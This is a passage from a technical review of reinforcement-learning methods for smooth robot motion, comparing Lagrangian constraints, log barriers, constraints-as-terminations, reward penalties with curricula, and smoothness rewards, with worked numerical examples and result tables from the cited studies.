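| 2 | 10 | 4 | 9.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 9.25 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 9.88 | 1.56 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 10.31 | 2.09 |
| 6 | 12 | 2 | 10.22 | 2.27 |

Under the standard rule, acceleration is back at the limit by round 2, but the weight is still 4, so acceleration keeps falling to 8. The weight then drops to zero, acceleration climbs back to 12, and the cycle repeats every six rounds. The robot exceeds its limit a third of the time and moves more gently than it needs to another third.

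The damped rule is a proportional-integral (PI) controller. It adds a term that depends only on the current violation:

$$I_k = \max\big(0,\; I_{k-1} + (J_c - d)\big), \qquad \lambda_k = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,(J_c - d) + K_I\, I_k\big).$$

The toy example uses $K_I = 1$ and $K_P = 0.5$. The new proportional term raises the weight as soon as a violation appears and removes that extra weight as the violation shrinks, so the swings die out.

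Stooke and colleagues derive the same effect for the general problem of minimising $f(x)$ while holding $g(x)$ at zero, where $x$ stands for the policy's parameters. With the standard rule, $x$ follows the equation of an oscillator:

$$\ddot{x} + A\,\dot{x} + \alpha\, g(x)\,\nabla g = 0.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the matrix $A$ supplies the damping, which depends on the curvature of $f$ and $g$. The proportional term adds $\beta\,\nabla g\,\nabla g^{\top}$ to $A$, where $\beta$ is the term's strength. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so it can increase the damping but not reduce it.

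They tested the PI rule on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots, including a four-legged one with twelve joints, travel to goals while avoiding hazards. The standard rule overshot or oscillated in most of the environments. In one of them, a step size a hundred times larger also removed the oscillation, but the robot earned less reward because the weight jumped between extremes from one round to the next. The PI rule kept the reward high over a wide range of step sizes. Adding a term that responds to how fast the cost is rising could prevent overshoot altogether. The experiments show that the PI rule steadies training, but they do not test it on smooth motion because the costs were for touching hazards.

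The accumulated total can also cause problems. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) points out that it grows rapidly when the limit is tight and the initial policy is far from meeting it. If a robot with a limit of 10 spends its first 20 rounds at 50, the total reaches 800. Even if the robot then stopped moving, the total would take 80 more rounds to return to zero. The paper replaces the total with a weighted average of violations, which cannot exceed the largest of them. Without the total, however, a small, persistent violation no longer drives the weight up indefinitely, which is why Stooke and colleagues consider the integral term necessary.

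The step sizes also depend on the scale of the reward, a problem that setting a limit in physical units should have removed. If an engineer multiplies every task reward by 10, the best policy and the limit stay the same, but the multiplier has to become ten times larger, and so do $K_P$ and $K_I$ if training is to proceed as before. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost's influence on each policy update to match the reward's. With this correction, training went almost identically when they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

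### A floor on task performance

For smoothness, the harder problem is often choosing the limit in the first place. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, avoid it by reversing the usual roles. They put the constraint on the task and minimise the control effort:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \ge R_{\min}.$$

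The engineer sets a minimum level of performance, such as walking at 0.5 m/s, and training searches for the least effort that achieves it, so the engineer doesn't need to know in advance how gentle the motion can be. The multiplier now applies to the task reward. It increases while the robot performs below the minimum and decreases once the robot exceeds it.

Bohez and colleagues first tried this on three simulated benchmark tasks, using the size of the control forces as the cost. They compared it with training on the task reward alone and on the benchmark's own reward, which includes a fixed bonus for low effort. Each cell gives the task reward (at most 1), then the control penalty.

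| Task | Task reward alone | Fixed effort term | Floor on task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | 0.885, 1.92 | 0.895, 0.73 | 0.891, 0.30 |
| Humanoid standing | 0.964, 37.2 | 0.952, 27.5 | 0.961, 5.6 |
| Humanoid walking | 0.953, 26.8 | 0.957, 29.6 | 0.869, 21.6 |

On the standing task, the penalty was 80% lower than with the fixed effort term, at almost the same task reward. Part of the reduction came from standing with the legs closer together. On the walking task, the humanoid reduced effort partly by slowing down, so its task reward fell. This is the main drawback of a floor on task reward, since training doesn't reward the robot for exceeding the minimum. The comparison also favours the new method somewhat, because the benchmark's effort term is a single setting that nobody tuned to reduce effort on these tasks.

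The locomotion experiment is closer to engineering practice. It simulated Minitaur, a four-legged robot with two motors per leg, on rough ground, with noisy sensors, a 20-millisecond control delay and a realistic motor model. The task reward was forward speed, and the cost was mainly the motors' power consumption. The alternative used a fixed penalty weight and capped the speed reward at the target, so going faster earned no extra speed reward. Of the four fixed weights, 0.001 generally came closest to the target speed.

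| Target speed (m/s) | Speed error, fixed weight (m/s) | Power penalty (W) | Speed error, floor (m/s) | Power penalty (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.01 | 104 | +0.01 | 127 |
| 0.2 | −0.01 | 210 | +0.03 | 107 |
| 0.3 | +0.06 | 155 | +0.04 | 90 |
| 0.4 | +0.06 | 196 | +0.05 | 133 |
| 0.5 | +0.13 | 251 | +0.05 | 143 |

At four of the five speeds, the floor cut the power penalty by about 30% to 50%. Tripling the fixed weight to 0.003 left the robot standing still at every target. A wrong weight can therefore make the robot fail the task entirely, which the floor prevents if training succeeds. The figures are noisy, however. Walking at 0.1 m/s shouldn't take more power than walking at 0.3 m/s, but with the floor it did, so some of the differences probably reflect which gait each training run happened to find.

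A single multiplier oscillated here too, and the robot alternated between walking too fast and too slowly for much of its training. Bohez and colleagues replaced the single multiplier with a neural network that outputs a separate one for each state of the robot, so the multiplier could rise in states where the robot was struggling without rising everywhere. The robot then tracked its target speed more closely and used slightly less power.

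They describe this version as a constraint on every step, but it only requires the expected discounted sum of future speeds to reach the floor from every state. A robot could therefore still stop briefly if it were about to speed up.

Control effort is also only a stand-in for smoothness. A motor that pushes steadily against a load uses a lot of power without shaking, and a small, fast tremor may use very little. The method would work with a cost based on action rate or jerk, but none of these experiments used one. The only physical robot was a Sawyer arm, which had to reach for a target while keeping a cube visible to a camera 95% of the time.

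### Log barriers

The standard multiplier rises only after a violation. A log barrier instead starts pushing while the policy is still within the limit. *IPO* (2019), short for interior-point policy optimization, adds one barrier term for each constraint:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) + \frac{1}{b}\sum_i \log\big(d_i - J_{c,i}(\pi)\big).$$

The number $b$ sets how sharply the barrier rises. Differentiating one term shows how hard it pushes the cost down:

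$$\text{push} = \frac{1}{b\,(d - J_c)}.$$

If the cost is measured as a fraction of its limit, so that $d = 1$, and $b = 20$, the push is 0.1 at half the limit, 0.5 at 90%, 5 at 99%, and 50 at 99.9%. The penalty grows much more slowly, from 0.035 at half the limit to 0.345 at 99.9%.

The slope grows without bound as the cost approaches the limit, which in theory keeps the policy within it but also makes training sensitive to noise, because the algorithm estimates the cost from a finite number of simulated runs. If the true cost is 99% of the limit and the estimate is 99.9%, the push away from the limit is ten times too strong.

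The policy settles where the barrier pushes the cost down as strongly as the task reward pushes it up. If the task reward rises by 1 for each unit of extra cost, that point is at 95% of the limit for $b = 20$ and at 98% for $b = 50$. A larger $b$ leaves less of the permitted range unused, but *CSPO* (2026) warns that it also makes the gradients near the boundary steeper. Although the push is weaker at any fixed distance from the limit, since the formula divides by $b$, the policy settles closer to the limit, where the push changes much faster. An error of two percentage points in the estimated cost is harmless at 95% but puts the policy on the barrier at 98%.

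A more basic difficulty arises at the start of training. A randomly initialised walking robot falls over, drags its shins and exceeds most of its limits, so $d - J_c$ is negative and has no logarithm. One remedy is to pick a violated constraint, train only to reduce that cost until it is within its limit, and move on to the next. Kim and colleagues considered this too slow for the eleven constraints on their walking robots, partly because the constraints interact. They relax each limit temporarily instead. At update $k$, the limit becomes

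$$d_k = \max\big(d,\; J_c(\pi_k) + \rho\, d\big),$$

where $\rho$ sets how far to relax it. Take their limit of 2.5% on steps with unwanted body contact, and suppose $\rho$ is 0.1 and the untrained robot has such contact in 40% of steps. The temporary limit is 40 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 40.25%, so the robot starts just inside it and the barrier pushes hard. Once contact falls to 38%, the limit falls to 38.25%. The limit follows the robot down until contact reaches 2.25%, when it settles at its true value of 2.5%.

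This repair changes what the barrier can guarantee. At the start of every update, the gap between the cost and the temporary limit is at least $\rho d$, so the push can never exceed

$$\frac{1}{b\,\rho\, d}.$$

If the task reward pushes the policy harder than this maximum, the policy can stay above its true limit, because the temporary limit moves up to accommodate it. Making either $b$ or $\rho$ ten times larger reduces the barrier's maximum push to a tenth, which probably explains why Kim and colleagues found that the policy violated the limit on uncommanded body motion after each change. With adaptive limits, the barrier works somewhat like a penalty with a maximum weight, although that weight can be large enough in practice to enforce the limits, as it was for all seven of their robots.

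### Cancelling future reward

Multipliers and barriers both need an estimate of the long-run cost of each constraint, usually from an additional neural network or an additional output of a shared one. Chane-Sane and colleagues wanted to avoid this extra machinery in CaT, which stands for constraints as terminations. Their method uses stochastic termination: a violation cancels future reward with a certain probability. In practice, training simply scales the reward down by that probability:

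$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t \Big[\prod_{k=0}^{t} (1 - \delta_k)\Big]\, r_t.$$

The termination probability $\delta$ depends on how far each constrained quantity $i$ exceeds its limit:

$$\delta = \max_i \; p_i \cdot \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{v_i}{m_i}\right).$$

Here $v_i$ is the size of the violation (zero within the limit), $m_i$ is a running average of the largest violations in recent training data, and $p_i$ is a maximum probability that the engineer chooses. Suppose a joint accelerates at 810 rad/s² when the limit is 800, with $m_i$ = 40 and $p_i$ = 0.25. The violation is 10, so $\delta$ is 0.25 × 10/40 = 0.0625. This reduces the reward at that step and every later one by 6.25%. After twenty such steps in a row, 0.9375²⁰, or about 27%, of the later reward remains.

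"Termination" is a slightly misleading name, because the simulated robot keeps moving after a violation and can learn to recover. A robot that quickly gets back within its limit keeps more of its future reward than one that continues to exceed it.

The rule gets stricter during training as the running maximum falls. Once the robot stops making violations of 40, the maximum shrinks, and when it reaches 10, the same violation of 10 gives the full probability of 0.25. Twenty steps at that probability would leave only 0.3% of the later reward. The maximum probability controls how strict CaT is. For the smoothness limits, Chane-Sane and colleagues raise it gradually from 0.05 to 0.25 during training.

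Because $\delta$ is the largest value over all constraints rather than their sum, the robot loses reward only for its worst violation at each step. If its torque is far over the limit, a small excess in acceleration does not reduce the reward further. This keeps the total penalty manageable with more than 60 constraints, but the robot may not learn to respect a smoothness limit until it has reduced its larger violations.

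The rule needs no retuning when rewards are rescaled, which is an advantage over a multiplier. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step and has an expected discounted total of 100. A termination probability of 0.0625 then reduces that total by 6.25. If an engineer multiplies all rewards by 10, the loss becomes 62.5, which is the same share of the new total. Adding a constant to the reward does change the balance, and the rewards must not be negative. If all the expected rewards were negative, termination would cancel some of that loss, so the robot would learn to violate its limits.

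Chane-Sane and colleagues tested the method in simulation on flat ground, using the Solo-12 robot's torque limit of 3 newton-metres. They trained each controller four times. The percentages are the share of time in which at least one joint exceeded this limit.

| Method | Tracking reward | Torque violations |
|---|---|---|
| CaT | 683 (± 6) | 0.5% |
| N-P3O, a clipped penalty | 593 (± 50) | 8% |
| Maximum probability of 1 for every constraint | 0 | Not applicable |
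| Termination at any violation | 0 | Not applicable |

N-P3O penalises a cost in proportion to its excess over the limit and applies no penalty below it. CaT did better on both measures. However, the team had reproduced N-P3O themselves, and their controller learned poorly until they moved two of the gait requirements from the constraints into the reward. The method's developers might have got better results. The table also reports torque, so it shows that CaT can enforce a limit but not that it makes the motion smoother.

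Strict termination fails because an untrained robot nearly always violates some constraint, so it loses all its reward under every policy. If the probability of termination increases with the size of the violation, smaller violations lose less reward, and training can reduce them gradually.

### A barrier that stays bounded

In CaT, a robot loses no reward until it crosses a limit. Panchal and colleagues wanted their humanoid to back away from the limit before crossing it, without the infinite slope of a log barrier. Their method, DeCap, keeps CaT's termination rule and adds a zone of increasing risk below the limit.

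Let $x$ be the constrained quantity divided by its limit, so that $x = 1$ at the limit. The zone starts at 70% of the limit. Within it, the barrier is

$$u = \frac{x - 0.7}{1 - 0.7}, \qquad \phi = 1 - (1 - u)^{\kappa},$$

with the exponent $\kappa$ normally set to 2. At 85% of the limit, $u$ is 0.5 and $\phi$ is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. The termination probability is $\phi$ multiplied by 0.50 for the upper body or 0.25 for the lower body, which gives 0.375 or 0.1875. Above the limit, the probability continues from 0.50 or 0.25 towards 1 as the violation approaches the running maximum.

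Panchal and colleagues derived this formula by compressing a log barrier so that its value runs from 0 to 1. The compression also reverses where the slope is steepest. The table compares the two, with $b = 20$ for the log barrier. The log barrier is an amount of reward and the compressed version becomes a probability, so only the trend within each column is meaningful.

| Share of limit | Log barrier, slope | DeCap barrier, value | DeCap barrier, slope |
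|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.17 | 0 | 6.7 |
| 85% | 0.33 | 0.75 | 3.3 |
| 95% | 1 | 0.97 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 5 | 0.999 | 0.22 |
| 100% | Infinite | 1 | 0 |

DeCap's penalty rises most steeply as the robot enters the penalty zone, whereas a log barrier rises most steeply at the limit. Just below the limit, DeCap's penalty is nearly flat and close to its maximum, so moving from 99% to 95% of the limit reduces the upper-body termination probability only from about 0.50 to 0.49. A larger exponent widens this flat region, and Panchal and colleagues note that the barrier then provides less useful information for training.

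As a result, training restricts the motion even below the stated limit. The limit on upper-body joint acceleration is 20 rad/s², but the robot starts to lose reward at 14 rad/s². A single step at 17 rad/s², still within the limit, cancels 37.5% of the reward from then on. An engineer who wants the robot to use the full 20 rad/s² without losing reward would have to set the limit at nearly 29 rad/s².

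### Whether these are constraints in the strict sense

A strict constraint rules out any policy that violates it, however much task reward the policy would earn, while a penalty only makes the policy less attractive. The Lagrange multiplier comes closest to a strict constraint in theory, because a persistent violation keeps raising the penalty weight until no gain in task reward can outweigh the violation. But it constrains only an average, and only once training has settled. If an engineer stops training in the middle of an oscillation, the saved policy may exceed its limit, so it makes sense to measure that policy as well. An ideal log barrier always keeps the policy's average cost below the limit, but the adaptive limits that make the method usable remove that guarantee.

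Terminations are further from a strict constraint. Chane-Sane and colleagues start from a formal problem that caps how often the robot may violate each limit. That cap doesn't appear in the training rule, which uses the maximum termination probability $p$ instead. The engineer chooses $p$, trains the policy and then finds out how often it violates the limit, much as with a penalty weight.

The maximum probability also determines how much reward a violation must add to be worthwhile. With $\delta$ at 0.0625, the robot keeps 93.75% of its reward from that step on, so it gains by violating the limit if doing so would otherwise raise that reward by more than 6.7%. This threshold rises to 33% at 0.25 and 100% at 0.50. Only a probability of 1 rules out any gain from a violation, but the robot learned nothing when every constraint used that setting. CaT and DeCap are therefore best understood as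 penalties that take a share of future reward and depend on a limit in physical units. An engineer can still check that limit after training, but calling it a "constraint" overstates how strictly the method enforces it.

None of the four methods guarantees zero violations on hardware, because they all act during training and don't check the policy's commands once it is running on the robot. On the physical Solo-12, CaT's controller exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time on average over an obstacle course. At 50 control steps a second, that would be one violation every four seconds if they were evenly spaced. Even in simulation, where the physics matched its training, DeCap's humanoid exceeded its acceleration and action-rate limits in 0.10 to 0.16% of steps. If a single violation could break a gearbox, the robot needs something that restricts each command as it is sent, such as an action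 mapping that can only output commands within the permitted range.

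## The case for keeping smoothness in the reward

Enforcing a limit requires a specific number. A motor's torque rating or the height of a stair can provide one, but no data sheet gives the joint acceleration at which a walk stops being smooth. Freitag and colleagues therefore treat smoothness and energy use as things to keep improving for as long as the improvement justifies the loss in task performance. Even Ramirez and colleagues, who argue for constraints, accept that a penalty may suit a soft preference better.

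### What a limit leaves alone

Suppose a robot needs joint accelerations of up to 300 rad/s² to climb stairs but only 50 to walk on flat ground. A per-step limit has to be at least 300, so on flat ground the robot can shake its joints at accelerations between 50 and 300 without losing reward. Separate limits for each terrain would fix this, but the engineer would have to list the terrains in advance.

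The same penalty weight works on flat ground and on stairs. On flat ground, moving smoothly barely reduces the robot's task reward, so training removes the shaking. On stairs, high acceleration increases the task reward by more than the penalty, so the robot uses it.

An average limit comes closer to this behaviour. While the limit is binding, its Lagrange multiplier acts as a single weight across all terrains. But once the policy's average falls below the limit, the multiplier falls towards zero and training stops favouring smoother motion, even if the robot could move more smoothly without doing the task any worse.

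The usual squared penalty, $w\,c^2$, has a slope of $2wc$, so the incentive to move more smoothly is half as strong at 50 rad/s² as at 100 and continues to weaken toward zero as the motion gets smoother. This is probably an advantage, since there is little reason to give up speed to make already smooth motion smoother.

Penalties are also easy to add, because every training program already has a function that computes the reward, and a penalty is one more line in it. They don't require an extra network to predict costs, a step size for a multiplier or a barrier to sharpen. This advantage is smaller against CaT, which doesn't require these either and also works with standard algorithms.

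### The standard penalty terms

A typical set of penalties appears in Lee, Bjelonic and colleagues (2024), *Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots*. Their robot has four legs with a powered wheel at the end of each. One policy chooses the robot's speed and direction ten times a second. Another converts those choices into joint and wheel commands 50 times a second, and its reward includes these terms:

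$$r_{\text{torque}} = -\sum_i \tau_i^2$$

$$r_{\text{motion}} = -c \sum_{i=1}^{12} \big(\dot q_i^{\,2} + 0.01\,\ddot q_i^{\,2}\big)$$

$$r_{\text{command}} = -c \sum_{i=1}^{12} \Big[(q^*_{i,t} - q^*_{i,t-1})^2 + (q^*_{i,t} - 2q^*_{i,t-1} + q^*_{i,t-2})^2\Big]$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the torque at joint $i$, $\dot q_i$ and $\ddot q_i$ are the joint's speed and acceleration, $q^*_{i,t}$ is the angle the policy commands at step $t$, and $c$ is a scaling factor. Lee and colleagues penalize torque to protect the motors and save energy, speed and acceleration to avoid vibration, and changes in the command to smooth the joints' paths.

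Even with a factor of 0.01 on acceleration, the motion term is mainly a penalty on fast vibration. If a joint swings back and forth at $f$ cycles per second, its peak acceleration is $2\pi f$ times its peak speed, so the acceleration part of the penalty is $0.01\,(2\pi f)^2$ times the speed part. This ratio is 0.4 at one cycle per second, a plausible stepping rate, and about 40 at ten cycles per second.

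The command term contains two squared differences because the first alone does not distinguish steady motion from shaking. If a joint's target moves by 0.1 radians at every step in the same direction, the first difference contributes 0.01 per step and the second contributes nothing. If the target alternates between 0 and 0.1, the first difference again contributes 0.01, but the second contributes 0.04, which makes the total penalty five times as large.

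Two other terms in the same reward do have a threshold. The penalty on knee angle is zero until the knee passes an angle beyond which it might flip the wrong way, and the penalty on body height is zero within 5 cm of the target. Lee and colleagues set no threshold for acceleration or for changes in the command, which suggests they had none in mind.

The robot later covered 8.3 km in a district of Zurich at an average of 1.68 m/s. The team had to stop it when children were in its path, when the planned path was impassable and when it lost track of its position, but never because of rough motion. This shows that ordinary penalties can produce a controller fit for long outdoor runs, although the team did not train a controller with smoothness limits for comparison.

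### Adding the penalty later

Critics of penalties mainly object that they interfere with learning. An untrained robot hasn't learned to earn task reward, but it can reduce its penalties immediately by moving less. If the weight is large, training may produce a robot that hardly moves. Defenders of penalties respond that the weight can start small.

Robotics researchers have tried raising the weights of some reward terms as training progresses. According to Freitag and colleagues, Hwangbo and colleagues trained legged robots in 2019 by concentrating on locomotion at first and gradually increasing the weight of the other costs. In 2022, Leyendecker and colleagues found that a robot arm learning assembly tasks was very sensitive to individual weights and got stuck when it trained on the full reward, so they raised the weights as its success rate improved. Pathare and colleagues tried a three-stage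 schedule for autonomous trucks in 2025, but found this kind of schedule largely ineffective.

Limits often need a schedule too. Chane-Sane and colleagues make their smoothness limits stricter during training, and Kim and colleagues relax limits that the policy cannot yet meet. Scheduling addresses the complaint about early learning, but it is used with both penalties and limits, so it isn't a reason to choose one over the other.

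Freitag and colleagues tested scheduling more systematically. They divide the reward into a task part, $r_{\text{base}}$, and a behaviour part, $r_{\text{aux}}$, which holds the penalties:

$$r_w = (1-w)\,r_{\text{base}} + w\,r_{\text{aux}}.$$

Raising $w$ in this formula also shrinks the task reward. The equivalent conventional weight is $w/(1-w)$, so $w$ values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 correspond to weights of 1/3, 1 and 3.

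In the first stage, $w$ is zero and the robot learns only the task. The second stage begins when the task reward stops improving. To detect this, the program averages the task reward over the last 1,000 steps, smooths the result, and fits a straight line to the 75 most recent points with a method that discounts outliers. It switches when the slope stays below 0.001 for ten readings in a row. The task reward must also exceed 1.5 times what random actions earned at the start, because a robot that hasn't learned anything yet also has a flat reward curve. After the switch, $w$ rises linearly to its final value over 200,000 steps.

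The method also reuses old experience. It stores the task and behaviour rewards for each step separately, then recomputes the total with the current weight to keep learning from first-stage data. Algorithms that discard old experience after each update, such as PPO, cannot use this part of the method.

Freitag and colleagues compared the schedule with training on the full reward from the start. They used two standard algorithms, SAC and TD3, and trained each controller three times. They tested in simulation on twelve tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, four robot-arm tasks from the ManiSkill3 simulator, and a wheeled robot driving to a goal. The behaviour part of the reward penalized large actions in the Control Suite. For the arm it penalized large actions, changes in the action and changes in joint speed, and for the wheeled robot it covered acceleration, driving speed and distance from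 a planned path. The table averages results across the two algorithms.

| Test | Final $w$ | Measure | Full reward from the start | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control Suite | 0.5 | Task reward | 0.419 | 0.594 |
| Control Suite | 0.5 | Full reward | 0.637 | 0.690 |
| Robot arm | 0.25 | Success rate | 62.1% | 97.6% |
| Robot arm | 0.25 | Full reward | 0.282 | 0.349 |
| Wheeled robot | 0.25 to 0.75 | Success rate | 52.4% | 65.8% |

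The schedule protects the task, but in the Control Suite results it also lowered the behaviour reward. With $w$ at 0.5, the full reward is the average of the task and behaviour parts. The task part rose by 0.175 while the full reward rose by only 0.053, so the behaviour part must have fallen by about 0.07. On average, the two-stage policies did the task better and used somewhat larger actions. That is probably a good trade, since small actions are of no use if the robot ignores its task.

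The gains were also uneven across tasks, which the averages don't show. In the task of spinning an object with a finger, SAC's full reward rose from 0.44 to 0.83 and TD3's from 0.46 to 0.77. That task accounts for more than half of the average gain in full reward on the Control Suite. On the arm, almost all of the gain in full reward came from pulling a cube with a tool, where SAC went from 0.00 to 0.29. Small gains and losses on the other three arm tasks cancelled out. The schedule makes a large difference only where the penalty would otherwise stop the robot from learning.

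Most details of the schedule mattered little. Switching after a fixed 500,000 or 1,000,000 steps worked about as well as detecting a plateau. Switching after 250,000 did worse but still beat training without a schedule. Raising the weight all at once was nearly as good as raising it gradually. Two rules based on fixed thresholds, one for the task reward and one for the training loss, also performed well on average, but they never switched on a swimming task because training never reached the thresholds.

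A schedule cannot make up for a final weight that is too large. At a weight of 0.25, the arm trained in two stages still succeeded almost every time, but its success rate fell as the weight increased, and at 0.75 it was close to zero with or without the schedule. This is probably because the schedule changes how training reaches the final reward but not which behaviour that reward favours. If the full reward is highest when the arm barely moves, a longer first stage only delays the arm learning to do that.

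The wheeled robot shows the same danger. Freitag and colleagues gave it 10 points for reaching the goal and kept this bonus outside the weighting. When they moved the bonus into the task part of the reward and set $w$ to 0.5, the bonus was halved in the second stage, and SAC could then score higher by optimising only the behaviour terms.

The results measure reward and success, not acceleration or jerk. They support scheduling as a way to stop penalties from blocking a task, but they don't show how smoothly the trained robots moved.

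### Rewarding smoothness only after success

Another way to keep the smoothness penalty from hurting task performance is to apply it only when the robot succeeds. *SmoothVLA* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Engineers usually train such a model to imitate human demonstrations, and some then fine-tune it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 for failing.

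Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning for success made the robot's motion rougher. They used OpenVLA, an openly available model, on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. The average jerk of the robot's hand was 0.374 m/s³ after imitation and 0.402 after fine-tuning, an increase of about 7%. On the longest tasks it rose from 0.402 to 0.448. Azimi and colleagues measured much higher values on a real arm, 16 to 53 m/s³, so the two groups may have scaled jerk differently, and the relative change is more informative than the absolute values.

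Their new reward for a whole attempt is

$$R = I_{\text{success}} \cdot \Big(1 - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |j_t|\Big),$$

where $I_{\text{success}}$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $T$ is the number of steps, $j_t$ is the jerk at step $t$, and $\lambda$ is the weight, which they set to 0.2 after a search. A robot that stands still has no jerk, but it fails and gets nothing. A successful attempt would need an average jerk above 5 m/s³ to score worse than a failure.

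At first sight the penalty seems too weak to matter. Average jerks of 0.402 and 0.374 give rewards of 0.920 and 0.925. The explanation lies in the training algorithm, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which makes several attempts at the same instruction and scores each one relative to the rest. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Here is an invented group of four attempts:

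| Attempt | Average jerk | Reward | Relative score, all succeed | Relative score, attempt 4 fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.930 | +1.24 | +0.59 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.924 | +0.41 | +0.58 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.920 | −0.14 | +0.57 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.910, or 0 if it fails | −1.51 | −1.73 |

If one of the four attempts fails, the gap between success and failure is much larger than the differences in jerk, so the robot mostly learns to succeed. Once all four succeed, the attempts differ only in jerk, and dividing by the tiny standard deviation magnifies those differences. The incentive to move smoothly therefore grows as the robot masters each task, much as in a two-stage curriculum but without a switching rule. When every attempt in a group succeeds, the weight $\lambda$ also cancels out of the relative scores, so doubling it would not change them.

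Li and colleagues report that fine-tuning with smoothness in the reward produced motion 13.8% smoother than fine-tuning for success alone, and 4.5% smoother than imitation. The percentages correspond to slightly different average jerks for the same model, about 0.347 and 0.357, so they are best read as approximate. Both values are below the imitation model's 0.374.

The smoothness reward also improved success rates. The team compared rewards on one group of LIBERO tasks, running each setting five times. With the smoothness reward, success rose only from 84.5% to 85.6% under standard conditions, but from 48.8% to 61.2% with unfamiliar backgrounds and from 55.7% to 64.4% with rearranged objects.

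Part of the gain could have come simply from variation in the rewards, because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt earns exactly 1. To check this, the team added random noise to the success reward instead of the jerk term. Average success over all the conditions was 46.5% with noise, 48.2% with the plain success reward and 54.1% with the smoothness reward. So what the smoothness term measures seems to matter.

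This is good evidence that smoothness and task success don't have to conflict, at least in simulation. The team did not test a physical robot. It also doesn't show whether a limit on jerk would have worked as well. The DeCap study compares limits with a tuned penalty, but on a humanoid.

### Limits for safety and a reward for smoothness

Some teams that build explicit limits into training still leave smoothness in the reward, as Kim and colleagues did for their walking robots. *Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does the same for a six-jointed arm that works near people. The policy has constraints on collisions, clearance around the tool when the tool shouldn't touch anything, hand speed (0.5 m/s) and joint speed (80% of each joint's maximum). Each constraint limits how often the arm breaks the rule, as Kim and colleagues'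 joint limits do.

The reward penalizes the squared first difference of the commanded angles with a weight of 0.001 and the squared second difference with a weight of 0.0001. These weights are very small. If all six joints' targets move steadily by 0.02 radians per step (1 rad/s at the arm's control rate), the penalty is 0.001 × 6 × 0.02² = 0.0000024. A position error of about 1.5 mm reduces the reward by the same amount.

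The penalties also affect only part of the arm's motion. A separate network estimates the risk of collision. When that risk is below 0.8, a conventional solver calculates the joint angles and uses the policy's output only as a starting guess. Above 0.8, the policy controls the arm directly. Lee and colleagues don't explain why they limited speed but penalized abrupt commands, and they don't report how smooth the motion was. Joonho Lee led both this project and the wheeled-legged one, so he may simply have reused the same pair of command penalties.

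In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) used CaT's termination rule to train a simulated four-legged robot with an arm on its back to reach target positions under lunar gravity. Strict limits cover unwanted contacts, toppling and hard foot impacts, and violating one cancels all future reward. Softer limits cover joint speed, joint torque, body speed and foot slip, among others, and exceeding one cancels future reward with a probability of at most 25%. The robot reached its targets with an average error of 3.22 cm and never violated a strict limit. It was outside the softer limits for less time than a robot trained without constraints, in the best case a tenth as long.

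Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues chose the limits to match the ways a legged robot can fail on the Moon, such as slipping, stumbling and landing too hard. They left out the arm's joints because the arm moves in free space and its low-level controller already restricts it. They describe the softer limits as strong preferences and expect some violations, so the difference they draw between a limit and a preference is one of degree.

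The reason they give for their smoothness term concerns its form. CaT needs rewards that are never negative, and subtracting a penalty can break that condition. A violation with termination probability $\delta$ then shrinks the penalty along with the task reward. Suppose the task reward at some step is 0.2 and the penalty for rough motion is 0.5, for a total of −0.3. A violation with $\delta$ at 0.25 changes the total to −0.225, so the robot gains by breaking a limit. Fast, rough motion tends to cause violations and smoothness penalties together, which makes this more than a curiosity. To avoid it, they pay a bonus for smooth commands instead:

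$$r_{\text{smooth}} = \omega_{\text{legs}}\,B_{\text{legs}} + \omega_{\text{arm}}\,B_{\text{arm}}, \qquad B = \text{average of } e^{-\Delta/\sigma} \text{ over the joints}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the size of the change in a joint's command since the previous step, $\sigma$ sets how large a change counts as abrupt, and the two $\omega$ are the weights for the legs and the arm. Because every term in the reward is now zero or more, a violation cannot raise the total.

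The bonus restores the incentive to respect the limits, but it doesn't make smoothness matter more during a violation than a penalty would. If smooth motion earns 0.5 more reward than rough motion at an ordinary step, the difference falls to 0.375 when $\delta$ is 0.25 and to zero when $\delta$ is 1, whether it comes from a bonus or a penalty.

Unlike a squared penalty, the exponential bonus also rewards improvement most when motion is already fairly smooth. Cutting the change in a command from $3\sigma$ to $2\sigma$ earns only 9% of the full bonus, while cutting it from $\sigma$ to zero earns 63%. With a squared penalty, the first cut would be worth five times as much as the second. Under the exponential bonus, a robot that is shaking violently therefore gains little reward by shaking slightly less.

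## The case for building smoothness into the controller

Penalties and limits apply only during training, so the trained policy can still command a violent motion. A third group of methods changes the controller so that abrupt commands are impossible, or at least unlikely, whatever the policy has learned. The engineer no longer has to weigh smoothness against the task in the reward, but the robot loses some freedom of movement.

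The strictest version puts a fixed calculation between the policy and the motors. *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints* (Kiemel and Kröger, 2020) uses one to keep every joint of a robot arm within limits on position, velocity, acceleration and jerk.

### Mapping each output to a safe acceleration

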